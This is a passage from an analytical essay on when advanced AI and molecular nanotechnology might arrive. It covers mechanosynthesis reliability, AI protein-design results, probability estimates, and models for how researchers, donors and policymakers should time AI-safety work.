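He was right that stickiness is a serious problem. For the carbon to move across, its bond to the tool must break before its new bond to the silicon does. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond to the tool is slightly stronger, at 5.20 electronvolts compared with 5.14 for the bond to the silicon. The carbon transferred in more than nine trials out of ten, although a chemist judging by these numbers alone might have expected it to stay on the tool about half the time or more. This is encouraging for the company but less so for anyone who wants to design a whole factory by calculation, because a 1% error in a bond's strength could reverse the predicted result.

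The results on bare silicon also look much as Smalley predicted. When the researchers pushed two things together, they got the reaction they wanted about half the time. They then changed the surface or the tool, as Drexler had recommended, and reliability rose above 90%. This is the strongest support for Drexler in these papers because it shows that his method of fixing a bad reaction can work.

It is not yet known how long Smalley's list is. So far the company can remove hydrogen, remove silicon and add pairs of carbon atoms, all on silicon. A factory that makes machine parts would need many more reactions, including ones that build solid, three-dimensional structures, and the three successes so far don't show that the rest will work.

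### From 18 atoms to a gram

One of the smallest devices in *Nanosystems* is a logic gate that takes up about ten cubic nanometres. A solid piece of diamond that size contains roughly 1,800 atoms, so a tool that adds two at a time would need about 900 steps to build it. At the 93% average success rate in the May experiment, the chance of finishing without an error is effectively zero. For an even chance, the tool could fail only about once in 1,300 steps, but it now fails about once in 15. The silicon-removing tool succeeded 163 times in a row, but that record is too short to show the required reliability because it is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%.

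Correcting errors would make the task easier. The microscope shows the result of each step, and in one case Blue and colleagues noticed a stray silicon atom and removed it. But each kind of error may need its own fix, and every inspection takes time.

Speed is a much bigger problem. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A single tool that placed two atoms every second would need about 8 × 10¹⁴ years to place them all, more than 50,000 times the age of the universe. The researchers work more slowly than that, because they take a new image after each small movement.

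Drexler's proposal therefore depends on huge numbers of machines working in parallel. In his 2015 talk he estimated that a milligram of devices would contain about 10¹² of them. Those devices were meant to work in liquid, so the estimate may not suit other designs, but it gives an idea of the scale:

| Tools at work | Time to build a gram at one pair a second | At a million pairs a second |
|---|---|---|
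| 1 | 8 × 10¹⁴ years | 800 million years |
| 10¹² (about a milligram) | 800 years | 7 hours |
| 10¹⁵ (about a gram) | 9 to 10 months | 25 seconds |

Nobody could build 10¹⁵ machines one at a time, so the machines would have to build one another. One machine would become more than 10¹⁵ after 50 doublings. If each doubling took 10,000 seconds, as in *Nanosystems*, all 50 would take less than six days. Most of the wait would therefore come before the first machine that can copy itself.

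The company's equipment is nowhere near copying itself. Its chemists make the tool molecules in bulk, but each tool works for only one transfer, and the microscope that positions them is an ordinary large machine. To get closer to Drexler's factory, researchers would have to reload the tools, build moving parts with them and then use those parts to position other tools. Nobody has reported doing any of these things with mechanosynthesis.

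### The chance by 2040

In 2022 the researcher Ben Snodin made one of the few attempts to estimate the probability of "advanced nanotechnology", which includes molecular manufacturing and any other nanoscale machinery with similar capabilities. To qualify, the technology would have to make a wide range of excellent products for no more than about $1,000 a kilogram, and produce its own weight in goods within three days.

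Snodin guessed that there was a 1–2% chance of molecular manufacturing by 2040 without transformative AI arriving first, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. His total estimate for 2040 was higher because he thought such an AI might develop the technology quickly. He put the chance that the technology is possible at all between 20% and 70%. If it is possible, his median arrival date was about 2110. He called these numbers very rough, but few others exist. In 2013, Hanson guessed that something similar was 100 to 300 years away.

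Snodin expected a long wait mainly because progress had been so slow. He thought researchers had come perhaps a tenth of the way in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take more than three centuries, so even his median of 2110 would require progress to speed up. He also saw little profit in the first few steps, which gives companies little reason to take them.

One critic thought even 1% was astonishingly high and put the chance below one in 10,000. The critic argued that no existing research programme was on course to succeed by 2040, and that without a huge new programme, a few researchers would have to make several breakthroughs in a row. Even with such a programme, the critic thought success unlikely. The critic also doubted some figures in *Nanosystems*. For example, the best tiny bearings that researchers have measured, made of nested carbon tubes, seem to have far more friction than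 Drexler assumed. Snodin found it reassuring that nobody had refuted Drexler, but the critic replied that scientists who decide the idea won't work have little to gain from publishing a refutation.

That last point is persuasive, and so are the technical doubts. But putting the chance at one in 10,000 requires great confidence about a field in which few people have tried very hard. Snodin answered that in the most extreme 0.001% of cases, he would expect to find that he had made wrong assumptions without noticing. He thought the main route to an early arrival was AI that greatly speeds up research without transforming the world, so his 1–2% estimate includes cases where AI helps.

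Both estimates are older than the company's results. Snodin doubted that microscopes were the best approach, but he thought that if the technology turned out to be easier than it looked, surprisingly fast progress with microscopes was perhaps the most likely way it would happen. Suppose the 2025 and 2026 experiments were three times as likely in a world where advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 as in one where it doesn't. They would then raise a 1.5% chance to about 4%, and a one in 10,000 chance to three in 10,000. A larger increase would be hard to justify, because a slow programme would also have to start with a few atoms on a surface, and four of the eighteen years in Snodin's forecast have already passed.

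The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a sudden advance was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless the work was secret. Reloadable tools, solid three-dimensional structures and many tools operating at once would all be reasons to expect molecular manufacturing sooner. Until some of them appear, a forecast of molecular manufacturing before 2040 has to rely mainly on help from AI.

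## Would advanced AI bring nanotechnology soon afterwards?

People have linked the arrival dates of advanced AI and nanotechnology since *Engines of Creation*, because Drexler expected AI to help design molecular machines and those machines to build faster computers for AI. The Foresight Institute planned a symposium on these feedback loops for 2010. In its announcement, the institute noted that economies had grown by at most 7% a year since the Industrial Revolution, while computing capability had grown by up to 70%. An economy growing at 7% a year doubles in about ten years, while one growing at 70% would double in about 16 months.

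Molecular machines could hasten advanced AI by building faster computers, but only if the machines came first. That looks unlikely now because AI is so far ahead, so the open question is how much AI would speed up nanotechnology.

### Hall's ten-year gap

In a post for the Foresight Institute, J. Storrs Hall guessed that "real AI" was about a decade off and real nanotechnology a decade after that. The post is undated, but Hall wrote it twenty years after Foresight's first conference in 1989 and just before a Singularity Summit. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from that year's summit on 3 October. Counting from 2009, Hall's guess puts AI at about 2019 and nanotechnology at about 2029.

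The first date was too early, and the second now looks very unlikely. The ten-year gap could still be right. If so, superhuman AI in 2028 would mean molecular manufacturing in about 2038. But Hall called the guess a futurist's intuition and did not calculate it.

Hall did explain why better design tools matter. *Engines of Creation* had predicted that automated design would let people create nanoscale systems too complex for human designers, even without human-level AI. Hall thought the prediction had come true for complex engineering in general, so early that people took it for granted. In the 1990s, for example, Hall wrote a program that designed a microprocessor from a description of the instructions it had to carry out.

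Hall, in *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, gave the same order of arrival. He expected each field to take off once its products could help make their successors, which neither field's products could do at the time. A satellite-navigation unit, for example, would have amazed an AI researcher in the 1960s, but it does not help anyone build the next AI. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them, while the tools that place carbon atoms on silicon cannot yet build any part of another tool.

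### Drexler's unblocked path

Drexler has a more specific reason to expect help from AI. His route to molecular manufacturing, first proposed in 1981, begins with designed proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into. Finding a sequence that folds into a chosen shape proved very difficult, but in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AlphaFold and newer programs that generate proteins have removed this obstacle after forty years of disappointing progress.

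Drexler does not think a factory is close, because a long series of developments must come first, starting with systems made of many proteins and continuing through several generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again, so the pace would depend on AI. He also thinks the technology matters less than it may seem, because more ordinary AI-driven advances in robotics and production would have broadly similar effects.

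Design was the bottleneck for proteins, but the Nanofactory Collaboration had plenty of designs for tools and stopped because it could not get a clear image of a diamond surface.

### Proteins that stick

Two results from 2026 show how well AI can now design proteins. Both concern binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule.

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) at Anthropic gave Claude models a long set of general instructions, a computing budget and the names of 16 targets. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should attach, installed design programs that anyone can download, and returned 30 ranked designs per target after 24 to 48 hours. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs. On the 15 targets that gave usable measurements, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound their target. Early projects of this kind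 had to screen between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find binders.

OpenAI relied less on specialised programs. In November, its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence that designed proteins bound to five targets. GPT-6.2 received each target's structure and the place where the protein should attach, and wrote code that generated a shape for the protein. A specialised program then supplied the amino-acid sequences, and others helped choose which candidates to make. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 of the 322 candidates (10.9%) bound. Of those 35, 18 bound to one target and only one bound to another.

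OpenAI's success rate is lower than Anthropic's, even though four of its five targets were also among Claude's. But the companies chose their candidates in different ways, which affects the rate. OpenAI's result matters more for nanotechnology because no specialised program exists for most of the parts a molecular factory would need. A general model that can reason about molecular shapes might be able to design some of those parts. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. In another test, GPT-6.2 proposed two sequences for the same new shape that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding, which is some evidence against simple copying.

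### From a binder to a factory

A binder only has to hold on to its target. Even an early version of Drexler's machinery would have to hold a workpiece, bring a reactive molecule to within about a tenth of a nanometre of the right spot, release it and repeat the operation on command. When Ben Snodin reviewed the field in 2022, nobody had shown that a structure made of proteins could do this.

A protein can bind to its target without changing the target's activity, as Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI*, a news article about the November result. Shanehsazzadeh also did not determine the structure of any of Claude's designs by experiment. The tests showed that 354 proteins bound to their targets, but their exact positions are still predictions. A drug developer can often start with a protein that binds, but an engineer building a molecular machine needs to know where every part is.

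A machine also needs many parts. Suppose it has 20 joints, each joint needs a newly designed binder, and each design has a 27% chance of working. If engineers make one design per joint and assemble the machine without testing, the chance that every joint works is about four in a trillion. If they first test 20 designs for each joint, 400 in all, the chance of finding a working one for every joint rises to 96%. Engineers can therefore make up for imperfect design with a modest number of tests, provided they can test the parts separately.

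This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but they are not. Claude's designs bound one target in 72 of 90 attempts and another in none of 90. The computer scores for the three least successful targets were only slightly lower than for some successful ones, so nobody could have picked out the failures in advance. A machine with even one joint as hard to bind as those targets would need a different design. Even 20 working joints would form only a frame, without moving parts or a way to control them.

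### Fewer experiments or faster ones

Those who expect nanotechnology soon after superhuman AI think better reasoning would replace most of the experiments otherwise needed to develop it. Bostrom (2009) wrote in *Superintelligence* that human brainpower is arguably the main limit on how fast technology advances. Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which a superhuman AI uses proteins to build a simple nanofactory. That factory then builds tougher machines, which copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air.

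In 2023 a computational physicist who simulates nanoscale materials argued that this scenario was implausible. An AI learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but a good quantum simulation of a chemical reaction can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. Experiments also require people to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out what went wrong last time. A fully automated laboratory would avoid much of this, but someone would first have to build it without nanotechnology. The physicist also doubted that protein machines would lead easily to stiffer machines, because a tool held by a wobbly protein can stick to the wrong thing as easily as any other tool.

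One of the Nanofactory Collaboration's designs, a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, shows why simulation may not be enough. The tool failed four times out of five in one set of simulations, but a later paper reported that it worked every time. Without clear images of diamond, the group could not find out which result was right.

The physicist guessed that at the current rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Part of the physicist's case was that placing a single carbon pair had proved too hard, but the team in Ottawa has since done that reliably on silicon. The physicist's more detailed discussion of AI also covered only about a decade and assumed no intelligence explosion. One reader objected that the problems people have run into are weak evidence about a much more capable AI, which might choose other materials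 or methods. That is fair, but the AI would still have to find out whether its choices worked.

The two sides disagree about how many experiments must be done in sequence, each depending on the last result, and how long each one takes. Better thinking reduces the number of these experiments, and better equipment shortens each one. Running many experiments at once helps only if researchers know in advance which ones they need.

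| Rounds of experiments in sequence | One day each | Two weeks each | Three months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 months | 4 years | 25 years |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 38 years | 250 years |

Protein design is the best evidence that AI can reduce the number of experiments needed, since researchers now test tens or hundreds of designs instead of tens of thousands. But the programs that made this possible were trained on a huge public collection of protein structures that scientists spent decades measuring. The best data for mechanosynthesis come from fewer than a thousand trials of a few reactions, all from one company.

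An AI could try to calculate results it cannot look up. Drexler says existing simulation programs can easily model the machinery his proposal needs, and stiff machines should be easier to predict than flexible proteins. Predicting which bonds will break is harder, because competing bonds can be almost equally strong, as they were in the Ottawa experiments.

Some evidence also suggests that AI can shorten each round. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to improve a method of making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch. They repeated this cycle six times. The team chose a task that suited automation. According to Scientific American, it used a green-glowing protein because the glow gives a fast, clear signal. But progress in biology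 still depends on laboratory experiments that take time and money, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out. Robots that mix liquids are also much more advanced than any that could run a microscope in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero.

Nanotechnology could follow advanced AI within months only if developing it took few experiments and each was very quick. Nobody has shown either for anything like a molecular machine. A wait of many decades would require superhuman AI to make little difference to the number of experiments or the time each takes, which is hard to believe given what much weaker AI has done for protein design. It is hard to tell from the evidence whether the wait would be closer to five years or thirty.

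### Putting the chances together

Someone who is unsure about both technologies can combine the possibilities with a standard formula:

P(nano) = P(AI) × P(nano given AI) + P(no AI) × P(nano without AI)

Suppose transformative AI may arrive before 2040 and before molecular manufacturing does. If it does, the chance of molecular manufacturing by 2040 is 30%; if it doesn't, the chance is 1.5%. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving that early, the total chance of molecular manufacturing by 2040 is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1.5%, or about 4%. If AI has an 80% chance, the total is about 24%. A person's forecast for molecular manufacturing can therefore rise about sixfold because their forecast for AI has changed, without any new evidence about chemistry.

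Snodin estimated a 4–5% chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040. He put the chance of transformative AI by then at 16%, the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at 50%, and the chance that AI would develop it in time, if it is possible, at 40%. Multiplying these gives about 3%, to which he added his 1–2% for nanotechnology arriving without such AI. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* repeats the total and stresses, as Snodin did, that the estimate is unstable.

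Snodin's 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040 is the easiest part of this estimate to update. The expert panel's median answers in 2026 imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so someone who trusts the panel has little reason to change Snodin's total. Someone who puts the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 80% but accepts the rest of Snodin's reasoning would raise the total to about 16%.

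Even that may be too low, because the chance of nanotechnology given AI depends on when the AI arrives. If the work takes ten years, AI must arrive by 2030 for nanotechnology to follow by 2040. People who think AI is very likely by 2040 usually expect it early in that period, so they should also use a higher figure for nanotechnology given AI.

The chance that advanced AI would lead to nanotechnology is the least known of the three inputs. Forecasters can check their AI dates against benchmarks, revenue and the pace of research inside AI companies. The chance of nanotechnology without AI is also very uncertain, but it hardly affects the total when AI is likely. If the chance of AI is 80%, raising the chance of nanotechnology without AI from 0.01% to 2% adds only 0.4 percentage points to the total. Raising the chance of nanotechnology given AI from 5% to 60% increases AI's contribution to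 the total from 4% to 48%.

The chance that advanced AI would soon bring nanotechnology cannot be higher than the chance that nanotechnology is possible at all, which Snodin put between 20% and 70%. There is very little evidence of how much lower it might be, since no AI has yet taken a molecular machine from design to working device. An AI-designed protein device that repeatedly placed reactive molecules where intended would be the first direct evidence, especially if the researchers reported how many rounds of experiments it took.

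## In principle, how should the expected date change today's priorities?

Suppose a researcher who wants to make advanced AI safer can choose between two projects. One takes a year, and the other takes six years but would do three times as much good. Either project helps only if the researcher finishes it before AI transforms the world, so its expected value is its benefit multiplied by the chance of finishing in time. If the one-year project has a 95% chance and its benefit counts as 1, its expected value is 0.95. The six-year project's expected value is 3 × *p*, where *p* is the chance that the researcher has six years, so it is the better choice if *p* is more than 0.95 ÷ 3, or about 32%.

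A project can therefore be the best choice even if it will probably be too late. Someone whose median is four years away, and who expects the same chance of arrival each year, sees an 84% chance of having one year and a 35% chance of having six, so the short project is worth 0.84 and the long one 1.06. With this kind of timeline, the short project wins only if the median is less than about three years and two months away. But the median alone doesn't determine the choice. Someone with the same four-year median who is sure that AI will arrive within five years should never start the long project, because it needs six.

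In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord applied this reasoning to whether he should write another book. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, and Ord used to think it was too late to write one. But he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at only one in five, so a book would keep 80% of its value. He guessed that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

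The two-project model leaves out a lot by assuming that the researcher already knows what needs doing, that nobody else is working on the problem, and that finishing one piece of work does not help anyone do more later.

### What early and late work can do

Ord addressed these omissions in 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. (An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.) His argument for waiting is that people who start later can see more clearly what is needed. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may discover that they chose the wrong part of the problem, that other researchers would have solved it anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Aaronson argued partly along these lines in 2008, when he advised leaving the Singularity to the few people already discussing it.

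Other work is worth more if people do it early. Changing a field's direction sooner prevents more wasted effort, and people who train earlier can use their training for more years. People who join a movement can recruit others, so the movement may grow exponentially for a while. Some research also has to go through many stages in order, and adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about the last reason, because the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

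Ord thought research on a specific danger could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while building the field or improving its direction could be worth ten times as much. These were guesses based on the assumption that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He allowed for some early research, for example to find out whether a danger was credible or to interest other academics in it.

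Ord's advice depends heavily on the date. If a movement grows by 20% a year, one recruit becomes about 95 people after 25 years but only 1.4 after two. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2028 has almost no time to grow a movement, and can also see the technology much more clearly than anyone could in 2014. By Ord's reasoning, that person should work directly on the problem. Someone who expects it around 2050 is in nearly the same position as Ord was in 2014.

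### When an unlikely date deserves the most attention

Most people are unsure which of these positions they are in, so they have to divide their effort between possible dates. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived 20 to 70 years later.

Owen Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows even roughly how hard it is to make AI safe. In that case, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. One extra unit of work then adds a chance proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the relevant work that people will have done by the time AI arrives. If AI arrives soon, *r* is small and each unit counts for more. The value of work on early arrival, relative to work on late arrival, is:

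(*p*<sub>soon</sub> / *p*<sub>later</sub>) × (*n*<sub>soon</sub> / *n*<sub>later</sub>) × (*r*<sub>later</sub> / *r*<sub>soon</sub>)

Here *p* is the chance of each case and *n* is how relevant today's work would be. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the three ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one on late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

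A second version of the model assumed that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, not on the total by the time AI arrives. The median estimate was three times as much past work on late arrival as on early arrival, so each new unit increased the work on early arrival by a larger percentage. The value of work on early arrival relative to late arrival was therefore 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival worth about 1.5 times as much.

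Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two versions, and tentatively concluded that people were neglecting early arrival. But individual estimates varied widely (from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total work, for example), so using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion.

The reasoning is still useful because it shows how large a chance of early arrival has to be. If work does *k* times as much good when AI comes soon as other work does when AI comes later, early arrival should have priority when its chance is above 1/(1 + *k*):

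| Times as much good if AI comes soon | Chance of early arrival needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 15 | 6% |
| 99 | 1% |

The median answers imply that *k* is 15 in the first version and 3 in the second. They also imply an 18% chance of early arrival, assuming AI arrives within 70 years. That is well above the 6% needed in the first version but below the 25% needed in the second.

A modest chance of early arrival can therefore dominate a decision, but only if we can do something useful about it. If nothing anyone starts now could help in time, *k* is zero, and even a 90% chance of early arrival is no reason to try. The date also matters little if the same work would help whenever AI arrives.

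Prioritising molecular manufacturing is harder to justify. Snodin put its chance of arriving by 2040 at 4–5% and assumed a 50% chance that it is possible, which leaves up to about 45% for later dates. To be equally worthwhile, work aimed at arrival before 2040 would need to do roughly ten times as much good, if its timing proved right, as work aimed at a later arrival. That is conceivable, since so few people work on the technology. But in most of Snodin's scenarios where it arrives by 2040, transformative AI comes first, so it would usually make sense to prepare for AI first.

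Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoid preparing for unlikely early dates because doing so will probably make them look foolish. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, preparing for that could be a good decision, but in most of the other 99% of cases the work will seem an obvious waste of time in hindsight.

### Spend now or save?

Donors can save money for later much more easily than researchers can save their working years. Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, explained why patient donors might want to save. RPTP, the "rate of pure time preference", is how much people prefer to have something sooner merely because it is sooner. Investors have this preference, so they demand a higher return for waiting.

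In Philip Trammell's example, investments return 7% a year, of which two percentage points compensate impatient investors for waiting. The cost of improving people's lives by a given amount rises 5% a year. A donor who cares equally about people this year and next can therefore do about 2% more good by waiting a year, and could do about 2.6 times as much by waiting 50 years.

Trammell limited this argument to gifts that improve people's lives at about the time they are given, so it does not cover research. The argument also assumes that the donor can keep investing. If there is more than about a 2% chance each year that the money will become useless, waiting does less good on average than giving now. For someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of arriving within 19 years, and is equally likely to arrive in any year if it hasn't already, the yearly chance of arrival is 3.6%. If AI's arrival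 would make the money useless, this person should already be spending it.

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models two donors who support the same cause, have fixed budgets and earn a risk-free return. In the simplest cases, the less patient donor pays for everything at first while the more patient one saves its money for later. Trammell found that this can hold even when the cause is preventing human extinction, because a patient donor may be able to buy more protection later. But in that example, money spent in a given year reduces only that year's risk. The patient donor still needs to know when the danger will come, because savings cannot prevent a catastrophe that has already happened.

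Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, included the expected arrival date of AGI in their calculation. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and each year can pay for research, buy influence over how companies develop AI, or save. Research and influence both make the world better prepared. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little when the world is very badly or very well prepared, and most when it is moderately prepared.

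Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer then searched for the spending plan with the best overall chance of success. These are the approximate shares of the money that the funder should spend each year until 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

By their estimate, funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. An earlier median date for AGI always means faster spending. A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is near but to save if it is distant, probably because the money then has time to grow until it can buy enough preparation to reach the steep part of the curve.

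The choice of spending plan also matters more when the expected date is early. With a problem of medium difficulty and a median date of 2030, the best plan raised the chance of success by about 39% in relative terms, compared with spending a constant 4% a year. With a hard problem and a median date of 2050, the gain was less than 2%.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook had spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of them. Cook and Corlouer thought its biggest weakness was how poorly it represented research that other people would do anyway. It also assumes that the funder cannot delay AGI.

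Their budget figures also show the danger of saving. They estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, had $32.3 billion. More than half belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published the model. Some large funders, including Coefficient Giving, have since sped up (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*).

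An early date could also be a reason for donors to save, if AI makes investors very rich. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a donor who expects transformative AI might plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money. They argue that philanthropists should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when they could hire AI workers instead of competing for scarce human ones.

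The high returns help a donor less if other donors earn them too. If everyone's money grows tenfold, then under Cotton-Barratt's assumption each dollar does a tenth as much good, so a donor who waited has gained no influence and has risked missing the chance to act. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that new money could crowd out old, and think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that donors may need years of experience to learn how to give on a large scale, and that AI could not speed this up.

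### Should people act as if the date is near?

Some people argue for planning around an early date even if a later one is more likely, because their work would make a bigger difference if AI arrived early. Fewer people would have had time to work on the problem, the danger would probably be greater, and it is easier to predict which companies would build the AI and how.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and MacAskill, accepts much of this but argues that more time also has advantages. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If the effective altruism movement keeps growing by 10–25% a year, it will have two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027. People will also understand the problem better, and the transition will probably be slower, which gives governments more time to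 respond.

As the field grows, an individual researcher becomes a smaller part of the total effort, while a donor whose savings grow as fast as the field keeps the same share of its resources. This is one reason researchers and donors who share a timeline can sensibly plan for different dates.

Taylor and MacAskill also asked how good the future would be if people prevented AI from taking control. Each estimated the chances of avoiding other disasters, such as a handful of people seizing almost all power. By Taylor's estimates, the future would be 29% more valuable if the automation came in 2035 than in 2027. By MacAskill's, it would be 54% more valuable. Both rated the future least valuable if the automation came in 2045, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

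Leaving aside which date is more likely, these figures imply that someone trying to prevent an AI takeover should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by about 30–50% more than in 2035. Taylor and MacAskill thought experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately might be able to do this. They advised funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, and people who want to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided to focus on 2045. They said they could easily have reached different estimates on a different day.

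A career choice shows how much leverage can matter. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, considers someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy that would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and their work stops counting then, they would accomplish the same amount with or without the degree, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness.

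But important decisions about AI will be spread over time. The post uses rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, who put 15% of the importance of those decisions before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. By studying, the person misses the first 15 points but gains 40% of the next 45, or 18 points, so the degree is slightly better than working now. The post then assumes that work before 2029 has three times as much leverage as work in the following eight years. This raises the loss from 15 points to 45, well above the 18-point gain, so the degree is clearly the worse choice.

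The factor of three comes from a survey that asked a slightly different question, but any factor above 1.2 makes the degree the worse choice. The result depends more on Greenblatt's dates. If only 5% of the importance fell before 2029 and the share for 2029 to 2036 stayed the same, the factor would have to be more than 3.6 for the degree to be the worse choice.

People also disagree about whether greater danger is a reason to focus on early dates. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, points out that someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may think most of the risk comes from AI arriving unusually early, and should therefore prepare for early arrival. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely may expect people to survive only if AI arrives late, and should prepare for late arrival, when disaster can still be prevented. Both can be right because effort matters most where the outcome is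 in doubt, as Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve shows.

Oscar Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on early dates are slightly stronger than those for focusing on late ones, and suggests planning for the date by which AI seems about 30% likely to have arrived. One reason is that people who prepare for an early date can change their plans if it passes, but those who prepare for a late date can't recover the lost time if AI comes early. Delaney also recommends specialising, with staff at AI companies concentrating on very early dates and secondary-school students on later ones, even if they all agree on when AI is likely to arrive.

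### Plans for more than one date

A group can prepare for several dates at once, even if each of its members prepares for only one. In 2026 Ord argued that governments and universities were doing too little to prepare for early arrival, while specialists in AI risk might be doing too little work that would take five years or more to bring benefits. Plans for a later date need to rely less on present conditions, because the leading companies, the main AI methods and the governments in power could all be different by 2035.

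Zvi proposed a test for such plans in November 2026. A plan is bad if it assumes more time than superintelligence arriving in 2027 would leave, or if it assumes that 2027 will be decisive and has no fallback if it is not. Zvi had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027.

Few individual projects could pass both halves of this test. A six-year project fails the first, and a donor who spends everything by the end of 2027 fails the second. The test is more reasonable for a whole field, which can fund both quick projects and slow ones and keep some money in reserve. Some work also helps at either date, since, as Forethought notes, research aimed at early arrival trains people who can move on to other problems if AI takes longer.

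Slowing AI down could also help by delaying the date, which is fixed in most of these models. For the person whose median is four years away, a one-year delay would raise the chance of finishing a six-year project in time from 35% to 42%, increasing the project's expected value by almost a fifth.

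## How has the argument over dates changed what people do?

People who expect superhuman AI within a few years have mostly asked for ways to slow it down, while those who expect its effects to take decades have mostly asked for better institutions. Companies, charities and lobbyists have already acted on such forecasts. It is harder to tell what effect the argument itself has had, such as whether talk of superintelligence makes people care less about present harms or makes countries race to build it.

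### Asking for brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total later reached 1,386. The signers said that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too quickly for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing this research.

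The signatories complained that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone and that nobody has the means to slow everyone down together, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much they disagreed in their published comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he believed a plan was better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. The signatures therefore show that many people inside the industry want the option of slowing down, but not that they agree on when to use it.

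Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the signatories. In September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. That reason is based on how fast AI is improving now, so it does not depend on superintelligence arriving in a particular year.

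On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives the details:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
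2. Government agencies, or outsiders they approve, test models and audit companies. The authorities can block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. Companies give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees.
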